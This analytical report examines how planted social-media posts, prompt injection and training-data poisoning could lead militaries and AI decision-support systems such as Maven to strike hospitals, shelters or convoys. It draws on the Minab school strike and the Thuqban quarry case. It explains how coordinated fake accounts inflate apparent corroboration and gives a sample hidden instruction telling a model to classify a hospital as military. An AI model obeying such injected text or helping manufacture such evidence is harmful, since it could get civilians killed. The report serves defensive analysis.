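# Planting false open-source and social-media intelligence so that civilian sites look like military targets

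## How public information enters the choice of military targets

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from public material such as social media posts, news, maps and commercial satellite images. Armed forces combine it with secret sources, such as intercepted calls and drone video, when they decide what to strike. Over the past decade, they have increasingly done this with decision-support systems, software that gathers and ranks information for people making decisions, including decisions about targets. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the United States military.

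Since anyone can publish, an adversary might be able to plant false material where a targeting system, or the analysts who use it, will pick it up. An army that trusts the material could then mistake a hospital, a shelter or an aid convoy for a lawful target. The adversary may simply want the site destroyed. It may also want the outrage that follows a provoked strike, which is an attack that the side under fire deliberately draws to gain from the harm it does. Many strikes on civilian sites involve no deception. When American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, US officials blamed an outdated record. Honest errors of that kind help explain how a false belief travels through a targeting system, but they are not evidence that an enemy could plant one.

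### Planted evidence, poisoning and injection

In a hypothetical case, an adversary wants the opposing army to mistake a hospital for a command post. The hospital has sixty beds and stands on the edge of a provincial town near the front, with a walled yard where ambulances and fuel trucks park.

An adversary can plant evidence by putting false or misleading material where an analyst or AI system will find it and treat it as fact. For a hospital, this might be a handful of posts in which supposed neighbours mention officers arriving at night. Training-data poisoning means placing material in the data from which a model learns, so that the trained model makes errors later. The adversary would have to do this long before the war reached the hospital's town, and the damage would appear as a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to misread walled compounds. Prompt injection is text hidden in a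 source that an AI system follows as an instruction. A web page about the hospital might contain a line, invisible to human readers, that instructs the model to classify the building as military.

These attacks call for different defences. An engineer can try to stop a model from following instructions in the pages it processes, and a developer can screen the training data. Neither precaution stops planted evidence, which only has to be believed to work. A system that gives the false posts reasonable weight and summarises them accurately has not malfunctioned, and an experienced human analyst could fall for the same posts. Checking whether the claim is true helps, but it takes time or an independent source.

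Deceivers can also make one source look like several. They may use coordinated inauthentic accounts, which one actor runs while posing as independent people, so that a single invention looks like the testimony of several witnesses. The reader of these posts may be a research agent, a language model that searches, reads sources and writes a report over many steps with little human help. Researchers who test these agents with planted evidence often report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent adopts the attacker's false claim.

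### From first report to strike

American officers call the path from intelligence to impact the kill chain. Bloomberg's investigation of the Minab strike, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes it in some detail. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who prepare targets for attack), lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part. The case of the invented hospital would reach them in roughly that order.

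Public information first enters when an analyst tries to explain ambiguous satellite images. Suppose that software comparing such images flags unusual traffic in a hospital yard. The analyst will look for an explanation, and posts, local news and online maps are where people say what a building is for. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike that Airwars, a British monitoring group, assembled from technology it says advanced militaries already use. It opens similarly, with algorithms flagging twelve sites in one month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

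In the fictional Airwars story, the system has scored a man seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, partly because of two Facebook posts that may endorse it. The analyst scrolls through machine translations of his posts but has only three minutes, which is too little time to verify the translations or the posts' authenticity. Because the story is fictional, it cannot show how often this happens, but it does show the step at which a planted post could influence the choice of target.

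Language models increasingly do the searching as well. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of such tools. It describes OSINT work as a cycle that runs from collection through processing, analysis and verification to a report for decision-makers, and finds that researchers have concentrated on collection and analysis and neglected verification. None of the evaluations of agentic systems in the sample involved anyone trying to deceive the agent. Hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, is a concern in more than twenty of the studies. Yet the review found an end-to-end hallucination rate for only one OSINT system, 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. The sample leans towards cybersecurity and police work, so it is only indirect evidence of what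 military analysts use.

If the analyst finds the case persuasive, a person or a system makes a target nomination, which is a proposal to add the hospital to the list of sites to strike. By then the evidence may have been reduced to a summary such as "local reporting indicates military use." That phrase could refer to nine witnesses or to nine accounts run by one person, and an officer later in the process cannot tell which without going back to the posts.

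Staff then check the nomination against a database. The United States still uses MIDB, a 1980s system into which staff often enter data by hand, according to another Bloomberg article, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, called MIDB "unable to meet current needs". A successor named MARS already runs alongside it, years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, nonetheless treats MIDB as the authoritative national database for all target lists and all no-strike lists. A no-strike list names the sites, such as hospitals and schools, that a military forbids its own forces to attack.

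The target database changes slowly, which would give a long-established hospital with a correct entry some protection, since a week of false posts is unlikely to overwrite it. In the mid-2010s some target records for places such as Syria were ten or twenty years old, former officials told Bloomberg. An effort that began in 2017 to refresh several thousand records for North Korea needed more than a year for the critical information. At least two tools in which analysts comment on imagery have historically had no connection to the database. A clinic that opened last month or a school hall that became a shelter yesterday may have no entry, and a false classification that does get into the database could stay there for years.

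*Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a retelling of Bloomberg's investigation by the Slovenian outlet 24ur, describes the later checks, which run in a fixed order. Staff check how reliable and recent the intelligence is, decide what effect they want, choose a weapon and estimate the damage to the surroundings. Lawyers then assess whether the site is a military objective, an object that an army may lawfully attack because it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction gives a definite military advantage. A senior commander gives the final approval. The lawyers depend on the same intelligence as everyone else, so they could apply the test correctly to planted evidence and still clear a hospital for attack.

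Other reviews depend on whether the commander wants them or whether staff are available. In target vetting, officials review the intelligence again, along with any disagreement about what a site is. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, although one former senior official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Specialists in civilian harm can map the people and buildings around a target, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten such specialists to one.

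Public material may also serve as a safeguard at this stage. Some targeting experts want each target automatically compared with public sites such as Google Maps, so that a person reviews the target when the two disagree. The Pentagon introduced an AI agent project along these lines in June 2026. For the invented hospital, an accurate map entry might stop the strike. But someone who has planted false posts can try to alter the map as well.

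After a strike, staff assess the damage, and their reports can inform the next target lists. Footage that bystanders or the enemy post online could also influence that assessment.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* recounts that Google, an early partner, pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter, and that Palantir took over. In the same piece, the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, describes today's system as "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots show each place's coordinates and elevation, what stands there, and whether it is friend or foe.

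The map draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among them. When an officer selects a target on the screen, the software proposes a unit, route and munitions for the attack. Every US combatant command now uses the system, Manson said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which is intended to secure long-term funding.

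None of these accounts gives the full list of inputs or the weight, if any, that a social-media post carries. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, includes text among the feeds that Project Maven set out to combine, but public writing more likely enters through the language model inside the system. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven takes in material from models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises relevant documents. Klare describes a larger role for the model. In his account, Claude joined Maven in late 2024, and commanders can use the two together to generate target lists by category, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The US military has since stopped using Anthropic's services, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic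 surveillance, and has brought in OpenAI and others. It remains unclear whether the documents these models summarise include open-source reports.

Accounts also differ on how much AI contributed to the choice of targets in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Klare, however, writes that Maven identified top-priority targets across the campaign, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that the system generated and prioritised targets.

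Much of the conflict disappears once finding a target is separated from ranking it. Albergotti's sources were talking about where fixed targets come from, and he himself writes that Maven can suggest targets and help rank priorities. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff fed existing candidate sites into Maven, that some of those sites emerged as recommendations for the first day, and that making lists took minutes instead of hours. On this reading, a false entry about the hospital would reach Maven as an established record, and ranking would move it along faster without checking it. An aid convoy would not be on a decades-old list, so identifying it would depend much more on fresh data and the software that interprets them.

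The scale of the campaign left little time to reconsider targets. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the White House. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said of his own company's product that in two weeks one person had planned twice as many targets as 50 to 100 people had in six months for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. He cites a Reuters report of 20 March, but the administration was still counting 11,000 targets at the end of that month, so the claim needs better support.

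Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decision on what to attack. It is less clear how closely they check the intelligence behind each target. Officials told Bloomberg that some of his staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that nobody could explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught anomalies. Such a function could find contradictions between sources, but it would help against planted evidence only if an accurate source in the system contradicted that evidence.

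### Maven's early use in Somalia

Outsiders can hardly test whether this kind of software makes strikes more accurate, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes relied on it. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published in The Intercept jointly with Airwars in November 2026, attempts such a test. According to Manson's reporting, Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The analysis compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before that date and the two years after.

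Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 before the rollout to 153 afterwards, while the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. Dividing deaths by strikes gives 0.39 before and 0.52 after, an increase of about a third, so most of the threefold rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. These figures come from a summary of the Intercept article, written without examining Airwars' underlying records.

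Other things changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The number of civilian casualties is disputed. US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of airstrikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two (The Intercept, 2020), although its internal documents tracked allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

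This kind of comparison cannot isolate the effect of the software, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Manson's book gives some reason to doubt the early models, whose detection accuracy fell below 30 per cent in new terrain under uncertain conditions and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

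One case from Syria shows more directly how a detection can lead to an attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. In both Syria and Somalia, the algorithms analysed imagery, so neither record shows what effect a false post or a fake news page would have.

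### Wider use

Text matters more in the Pentagon's later plans. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that directs the department to become an "AI-first" force and to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of its lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strike execution. Agents built on language models can read reports, posts and web pages in bulk, so public material would have more ways to enter their analysis than that of a system that only examines drone video.

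Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision support, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), which argues that reliance on large amounts of data makes corrupting those data a possible military strategy. The paper also says that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases, citing a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers the episode in one sentence and does not say how much the models contributed or whether any attack followed from their answers. If the report is right, planted evidence could deceive armies with far fewer satellites and informants than the United States has. An officer in such an army who asks a commercial model about a building may have little secret intelligence to contradict a false web page.

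## What the attacker must achieve, and why fake sources can add up

A false post about a hospital becomes dangerous only when someone with authority acts on it. *JP 3-13.4*, the US armed forces' joint manual on military deception, likewise identifies the target of a deception as the enemy decision-maker with the authority to take the desired action, and the objective as what the enemy will do or not do. The manual calls the channels that reach this person conduits. For planted evidence, the conduits would be public posts and web pages, then the analysts and software that read them.

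### Conditions for success

For the deception to work, four things must happen in sequence. An analyst or a software system must collect the material. Whoever reads it must believe it, at least enough to treat the site as a possible target. Other evidence, such as drone video or intercepted calls, must not outweigh it. Finally, a commander must order the strike before anyone checks the claim against a source the attacker does not control.

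The attempt works only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole attempt would work one time in sixteen. The real probabilities are unknown and will vary widely with the kind of site.

In the hypothetical case of the sixty-bed hospital, collection is probably the easiest step, because many people live nearby and write about the hospital, and analysts have reason to read about any large building near the front. The third step is the hardest. Maps, old satellite images and the army's own database all show a hospital, and the army can watch the building for weeks. False reports would have to persuade analysts that a known hospital has changed its use.

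A new shelter in a school hall has much less of a record to protect it. The attacker's main difficulty is getting analysts to see the false posts, since the shelter may exist for only a few days and analysts are unlikely to look for posts about a hall they have no other reason to notice. Live video of children and bedding could still save the shelter, but a crowd arriving after dark at a previously empty building could also look like troops.

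With a moving aid convoy, the attacker has hours at most. Someone must collect the false report and connect it to the right vehicles on the right road before they move on, so collection is harder than for the shelter. A drone following the trucks would normally provide better evidence than any post. But if the false report did get through, the final condition would be easy to meet, because an officer who expects the trucks to disappear has little time to check anything.

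### How reports add up

The obvious way to make a claim believable is to repeat it, and a short calculation shows how much difference repetition can make. Suppose one in a hundred hospitals near the front contains a command post. An analyst who knows nothing else about a particular hospital should then start with a 1 per cent probability, called the prior, that it contains one. Suppose also that a report of officers at a hospital is five times as likely if a command post is there as if it is not. This figure of five, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a report should change the analyst's mind.

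Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds. A probability of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies the odds by five:

1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99

Odds of 125 to 99 are a probability of about 56 per cent, so three weak reports have made a remote possibility more likely than not. One report would have raised the probability to about 5 per cent, and two to about 20 per cent.

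The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that once the truth about the hospital is fixed, one report does not make another more likely. Reports from three neighbours who each saw something for themselves are nearly independent. If one hidden author runs all three accounts, the second and third posts add no evidence, and the probability should stay at about 5 per cent. Even 5 per cent is too high if the author is hostile and would write the same posts whether or not the hospital contained a command post. Such posts have a likelihood ratio of one and leave the probability at 1 per cent.

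The analyst sees three posts under three names in either case. Analysts can also mistake repetition for agreement when nobody is deceiving them, for instance when three news sites rewrite one rumour. Experiments are needed to measure how often people and language models make this mistake, but the calculation shows how much damage it can do.

The analyst's starting estimate also matters. If software has already flagged unusual traffic in the hospital yard, the analyst might start at 10 per cent instead of 1. A single report then raises the estimate to 36 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 93. Deceivers have long found it easier to reinforce a belief the enemy already holds than to create a new one.

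### Committing to an explanation too early

A deceiver can exploit an analyst who settles on an explanation early. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) develops this point in a method for people and AI systems that reason together about causes. Two of the three patterns of deception it describes are mimicry and obfuscation. In mimicry, the adversary imitates someone else's known habits. Applied to targeting, this would mean making a hospital resemble the command posts that analysts have seen before. In obfuscation, the adversary keeps every explanation too weak for the analyst to settle on. This would not get a hospital bombed, but it might keep a real command post off the target list.

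Pareschi considers the remaining pattern, misdirection by overcommitment, the most serious. The adversary finds a wrong explanation that the analyst is likely to accept and supplies evidence for it until the analyst is confident in it. The three false posts about the hospital would fit this pattern if the analyst already suspected the building.

His proposed defence is to separate finding an explanation plausible from committing to it. To be accepted, an explanation must score above a threshold, which rises with how serious a mistake would be, and beat its rivals by a set margin. In a worked example about a respiratory outbreak, three explanations score 0.83, 0.78 and 0.76 against a threshold of 0.70. All three pass, but the leader is only 0.05 ahead and the method requires about 0.09. Someone using the method would therefore commit to none of them, and would list the evidence that would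 separate them and the measures that would help whichever is right. An analyst who treated the hospital this way would keep both "command post" and "busy hospital" open and look for an observation that could tell them apart.

A high threshold gives less protection if the analyst has miscounted the sources. Suppose that a commander requires a probability of 75 per cent before considering a strike. If the analyst treats fake witnesses as independent, three would bring the probability to only 56 per cent, but a fourth would bring it to 86. Pareschi's scores are not probabilities, but manufactured evidence could raise them too. He accepts that no method can fully neutralise an adversary who understands it. His adversarial example concerns attributing a cyberattack, and he has not tried the method on target selection.

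### How planting devalues honest reports

The likelihood ratio has been five so far, but planting false reports changes it. The ratio compares how often reports appear for each kind of site. Suppose a report appears 50 per cent of the time for a hospital with a command post and, through rumour or error, 10 per cent of the time for an ordinary hospital. Dividing 50 by 10 gives five.

Now an adversary plants reports about 40 per cent of the ordinary hospitals that did not already have one. Those without a report made up 90 per cent of ordinary hospitals, so planting adds 36 percentage points to the original 10. Now 46 per cent of ordinary hospitals have reports, while the figure for those with command posts is still 50 per cent. The ratio falls to 50 divided by 46, or about 1.1. One report raises the probability of a command post from 1 per cent to about 1.1, and three reports of this weight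 would raise it only to about 1.3.

An analyst who knows about the planting will therefore give such reports almost no weight, which protects ordinary hospitals. But the analyst will also give almost no weight to a resident who has seen a real command post. False posts that military buildings are shelters would similarly discredit truthful posts about real shelters. The danger is greatest when the analyst doesn't know about the planting and still treats each report as if its ratio were five.

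Agreement between reports loses its value even faster. With the original figures, three independent reports would appear at one ordinary hospital in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and at one in eight hospitals with command posts. If an adversary fabricates three reports for one ordinary hospital in a hundred, about eleven times as many ordinary hospitals have three reports, and the probability that a hospital with three reports contains a command post drops from 56 per cent to about 10. Even fabricating them for one in a thousand lowers it to about 39 per cent. Honest witnesses rarely make the same mistake independently, so a few fabrications can make up a large share of the cases in which witnesses agree and are wrong.

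A similar loss of trust can affect a whole institution. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that even a suspicion of poisoning does harm. Leaders who no longer trust their systems may decide more slowly, overrule the software or abandon it, so an adversary could gain even without misdirecting a strike.

### The published case for concern

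Most published arguments about corrupted data and targeting concern training data. Hershkovitz uses "data poisoning" more broadly, to include tampering with ready-made models and with the reference sources a system consults while answering a question. His definition therefore covers some of what a planted web page could do.

He points out that defence and intelligence agencies often adapt public models and use other public datasets and software. An attacker who corrupts a widely used public resource may therefore influence a classified model without breaking into a classified network. He expects the consequences for targeting to include missed enemy forces, attacks on friendly troops and systematic misclassification of military assets. He worries especially about satellite analysis because it is hard to check against what is on the ground, and a corrupted classifier might keep making errors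 for months.

People may not catch the error, he argues, because they rely on many of the same sources as the software, including Wikipedia, the news and scientific papers. If a false description of the hospital has reached these sources, an analyst who checks the system's answer may find the same falsehood and take it for confirmation, which in the calculation above would mean counting one report twice.

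The memorandum, which Israel's cyber directorate and its defence ministry's research arm supported, explains how an attack could happen but offers weaker evidence that one has. Its four main cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the manipulation of Wikipedia and a large image dataset, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, and none involves the choice of a military target. Hershkovitz also cites an experiment in which small stickers made vision models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the researchers had not poisoned those models. His claim that human observers or other sensors cannot check satellite classifications is too strong for a hospital, which a drone can film and an informant can visit.

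Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), by the legal scholar Samuel White, distinguishes poisoning from tricks like the stickers, which he compares to camouflage. He writes that poisoning happens long before a system is in use, mostly in peacetime. He warns that because militaries and civilians share and reuse datasets, corrupted data can spread into humanitarian systems the attacker never meant to affect. Once a model has been trained on the data, removing its influence may be impossible.

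Bresnick and Probasco are also concerned with the data a system analyses during a war. A decision-support system becomes more useful as it takes in more data, so militaries have a reason to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public material. Each added source also gives an adversary another place to plant false information, and AI makes forged documents and synthetic images cheaper to produce. They argue that an attacker who intends only to fool a targeting system may end up causing economic losses, civilian harm or escalation.

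Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States covertly corrupt the training data of rival militaries so that their systems misidentify American equipment or misread the battlefield. He made the proposal in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute. He thinks data poisoning takes few resources to carry out and many to defend against. Even an enemy that only lost trust in its targeting software might return to slower human methods.

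Conti is more cautious about how well it would work. He says corrupted data may make misidentification statistically more likely, but rejects the claim that they would "ensure" it. He writes that China and Russia are developing defences, including checks on where data come from and monitoring for unusual model behaviour. He thinks an engineer inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance of success, which is very different from posting on social media. He also treats civilian harm as a drawback, since an enemy whose corrupted system killed civilians could blame the United States, whereas someone trying to provoke a strike for publicity would want that harm.

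If Conti and White are right, training-data poisoning is a poor way to cause a strike on a particular hospital, because the attacker could expect only a statistical shift, with errors that might appear anywhere. Planted evidence can point to that hospital and arrive in the same week. Planted evidence deserves more attention in this setting than the literature on poisoning gives it.

### Classified sensors and human review

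A sceptic can reply that public posts hardly matter to a well-equipped army, because it has satellites, drones and intercepted calls, and its officers review each target before a strike. Former officials told Albergotti that fixed targets in Iran came from lists compiled over decades, which gives this reply some support.

Long observation of a hospital also makes a false claim about it less believable. Assume that a drone crew watching for a week would notice a command post nine times in ten, and that it sees nothing military at 95 per cent of ordinary hospitals. If the crew sees nothing, the probability that the hospital contains a command post falls from the 56 per cent that the three fake witnesses produced to about 12 per cent. If the drone instead makes a single pass that would reveal a command post only half the time, and the crew sees nothing, the probability falls only to 40 per cent.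 Sensors therefore give less protection to sites that an army has had little time to watch, such as a new shelter or a convoy.

The calculation also assumes that the posts do not influence how the crew judges what it sees. Cameras show trucks and people, but the crew has to decide what they are doing there. A crew that has heard about officers arriving at night may mistake an ordinary fuel delivery for a military one, and the drone flight that should have exposed the lie would then seem to support it. Suppose the rumour raises the rate of such false sightings at ordinary hospitals from 5 to 30 per cent. An analyst who treats a sighting as fresh evidence, and the three posts as independent, would put the probability of military use at 96 per cent. Counting the posts as one and allowing for the rumour's effect on the crew gives 13 per cent.

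Bresnick and Probasco describe a case in which access to secret intelligence did not prevent a mistake. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both government signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Bresnick and Probasco use the case to illustrate the risk of mixing sources. It is not evidence that anyone planted false information.

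Human review has a similar weakness when reviewers depend on the same information as the system. The database entry for the school in Minab had been wrong for at least a decade, and *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that a person consulting it would have reached the same conclusion as a machine. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also warns that these systems can contribute to target misidentification even when a human is formally in control.

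Security checks on data cannot replace an independent source. SC Media's *'The Flip'* reports a talk by Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force general who worked in intelligence and cyber operations. "Integrity means not altered," she said. "It has never meant true." A fabricated opinion poll or a fabricated post about a hospital would pass every integrity check if it were stored on a secure server. O'Brien now advises Cyabra, a company that studies fake online content, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

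She also spent years urging colleagues to use public information in classified analysis, because of an experience that suggests it is not always marginal. After an explosion near her base in Kabul in 2014, she used a Twitter feed to find the vehicle, the intersection and early casualty estimates while official reporting channels still had no information.

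## Strikes and near-strikes that followed wrong or missing public information

In five cases since 2022, armed forces attacked or prepared to act after they received wrong information about a place or vehicle, after correct information failed to reach them, or after a revealing video appeared online. Nobody has shown that an enemy deliberately planted the information in any of these cases. They are still the closest thing to field evidence, because outsiders can partly trace what the forces believed and who checked it.

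### The quarry at Thuqban

In early April 2025 an amateur analyst who posts on X as VleckieHond identified a quarry at Thuqban, on the outskirts of the Yemeni capital Sana'a, as an underground Houthi base. The Houthis are the armed group that controls the city, and the United States was bombing them at the time. She relied mainly on satellite imagery. According to Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts*, she also drew on an anti-Houthi account, apparently run from Houston, Texas, whose owner claimed to have found a missile launcher at the same coordinates.

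Anyone who saw both accounts would have seen two analysts agreeing, although one had relied on the other. She later said that she had privately marked the quarry as only a "possible" base, but she told her followers it was a base. It is not known whether anyone in the US military saw or checked the claim.

On 28 April an airstrike hit the location and reportedly killed eight civilians in their homes. Yemeni outlets reported children among the casualties. VleckieHond apologised, called her post "a very severe mistake" and published proof of a 500-euro donation to charity. She also said she was fairly certain Central Command did not take its targeting data from Twitter.

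Central Command says the same. In 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts*, an unnamed defence official says the military does not use information from open-source accounts on social media to select targets. The official declined to say whether the United States had bombed the quarry. A Pentagon spokesperson did not answer when Drop Site News asked whether the strike had drawn on social media.

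Drop Site News gives two reasons beyond the matching coordinates to suspect a link. The Pentagon has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on analytics software that takes in material scraped from social media, and people close to the military knew the account. In 2024 the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US Army's academy, praised the "ever-resourceful analyst" and cited her in a paper on the Houthi war effort. The paper relied solely on this amateur's work for a sentence about buried weapons stores at Houthi naval sites. But neither reason shows that anyone used her post about the quarry, and Drop Site News acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

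The post appeared before the strike, which is only weak evidence that it caused the strike. The analyst and the military may have separately misread similar satellite images, since digging and heavy vehicles at a quarry can resemble work on a tunnel. In that case, the strike would have happened even without her post.

Coincidences are also likely when there are many posts and many strikes. The American campaign had hit more than 800 targets by then. Suppose amateurs had posted a hundred suspected Houthi sites, and the military read none of the posts but bombed ten of the sites anyway because it was looking for the same things. If one of those ten was a civilian site, an amateur would have misidentified it before the military bombed it, even though the post had no influence on the strike. Outsiders would notice that site and overlook the ninety that nobody bombed.

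The timing is also weak evidence of whether the post led to the strike. 404 Media puts the strike "days" after the post, while the dates in Drop Site News imply about three weeks. In three weeks, the post could have passed through several people into a target file, but the military could also have found the quarry on its own.

The official's denial is limited too, because it covers only the selection of targets. If an analyst saw the post, ordered new imagery of the quarry and nominated the site based on that imagery, the analyst could truthfully say that the target had not been selected from the post. But the analyst would have looked at the quarry because of the post, which might also have influenced what they saw in the imagery. The denial also doesn't cover claims that reach the military second-hand, through a journal or a contractor's report.

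A dated target file would settle much of this. The Houston account posted about a launch site on 1 April. If the quarry was already on the target list by then, the posts cannot be the reason it was added. If it was added in the following weeks, the notes behind the nomination should show why. The Pentagon has not published the file or the notes.

Even a proven link would not make Thuqban a case of planted evidence, because there is no sign that either account's owner knew the claim was false. The case does suggest, however, that a deceiver need not be an enemy of the United States. A Yemeni faction or an exile who wanted the United States to bomb the Houthis would have a motive to invent bases, and an army on guard against hostile propaganda may be less wary of a source that shares its enemies.

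### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the American targeting database still classified the site as a Guard facility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database.

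Accounts differ on what the officers thought they were hitting. One person familiar with the strike said the building was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area (The Washington Post, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*). A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also reported that civil society groups considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

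An old record and a fresh tip about a commander could both have contributed, the record by making the building look military and the tip by making it look like an urgent target. A deceiver cannot plant a record that the Americans entered themselves long ago and failed to correct, but a recent claim about where a commander is staying is much easier to fabricate. No source suggests that anyone fabricated this tip, and its origin remains unknown.

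#### Missed checks

Each entry in the target database has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The agency responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post, and the volume of targets may have overwhelmed them. Planners added hundreds more locations in the weeks before the war.

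The site had changed visibly. By early 2016 a wall and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. A satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

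The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the pitch had appeared. The imagery's age alone would then not explain the mistake, because the evidence against the classification was already visible. Albergotti's sources said that without an earlier image for comparison, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military.

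The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a claim three sources made to CNN, that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. This seems to conflict with testimony from the Pentagon inquiry that some Central Command staff were counting on Maven to flag stale intelligence. The accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven. An alert that an entry is old is also a weak warning in a database where many entries are old, and it would not have shown that the building was a school.

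The remaining checks depended on people who were absent or short of time. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Officials in the inquiry attributed the lack of one to the staff cuts and to a decision to keep the specialists out of the planning. They could not say whether a review would have caught the error. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting of the intelligence.

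#### The strike and the number of dead

The attack came on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran, soon after the bombing of the country began. Staff were phoning parents to fetch their children. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times. One father had come for his sons, aged seven and eight, who both died. He told The Washington Post that he heard three or four large explosions, which knocked him off his feet.

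The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials also reported more than 150 dead, about 120 of them schoolchildren. The Washington Post, citing Iranian state media, reports at least 175 dead. The New Arab, citing state media, reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 in total, while Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites the same media for 168 dead in all, most of them children. One of these two outlets probably misread the 168 figure.

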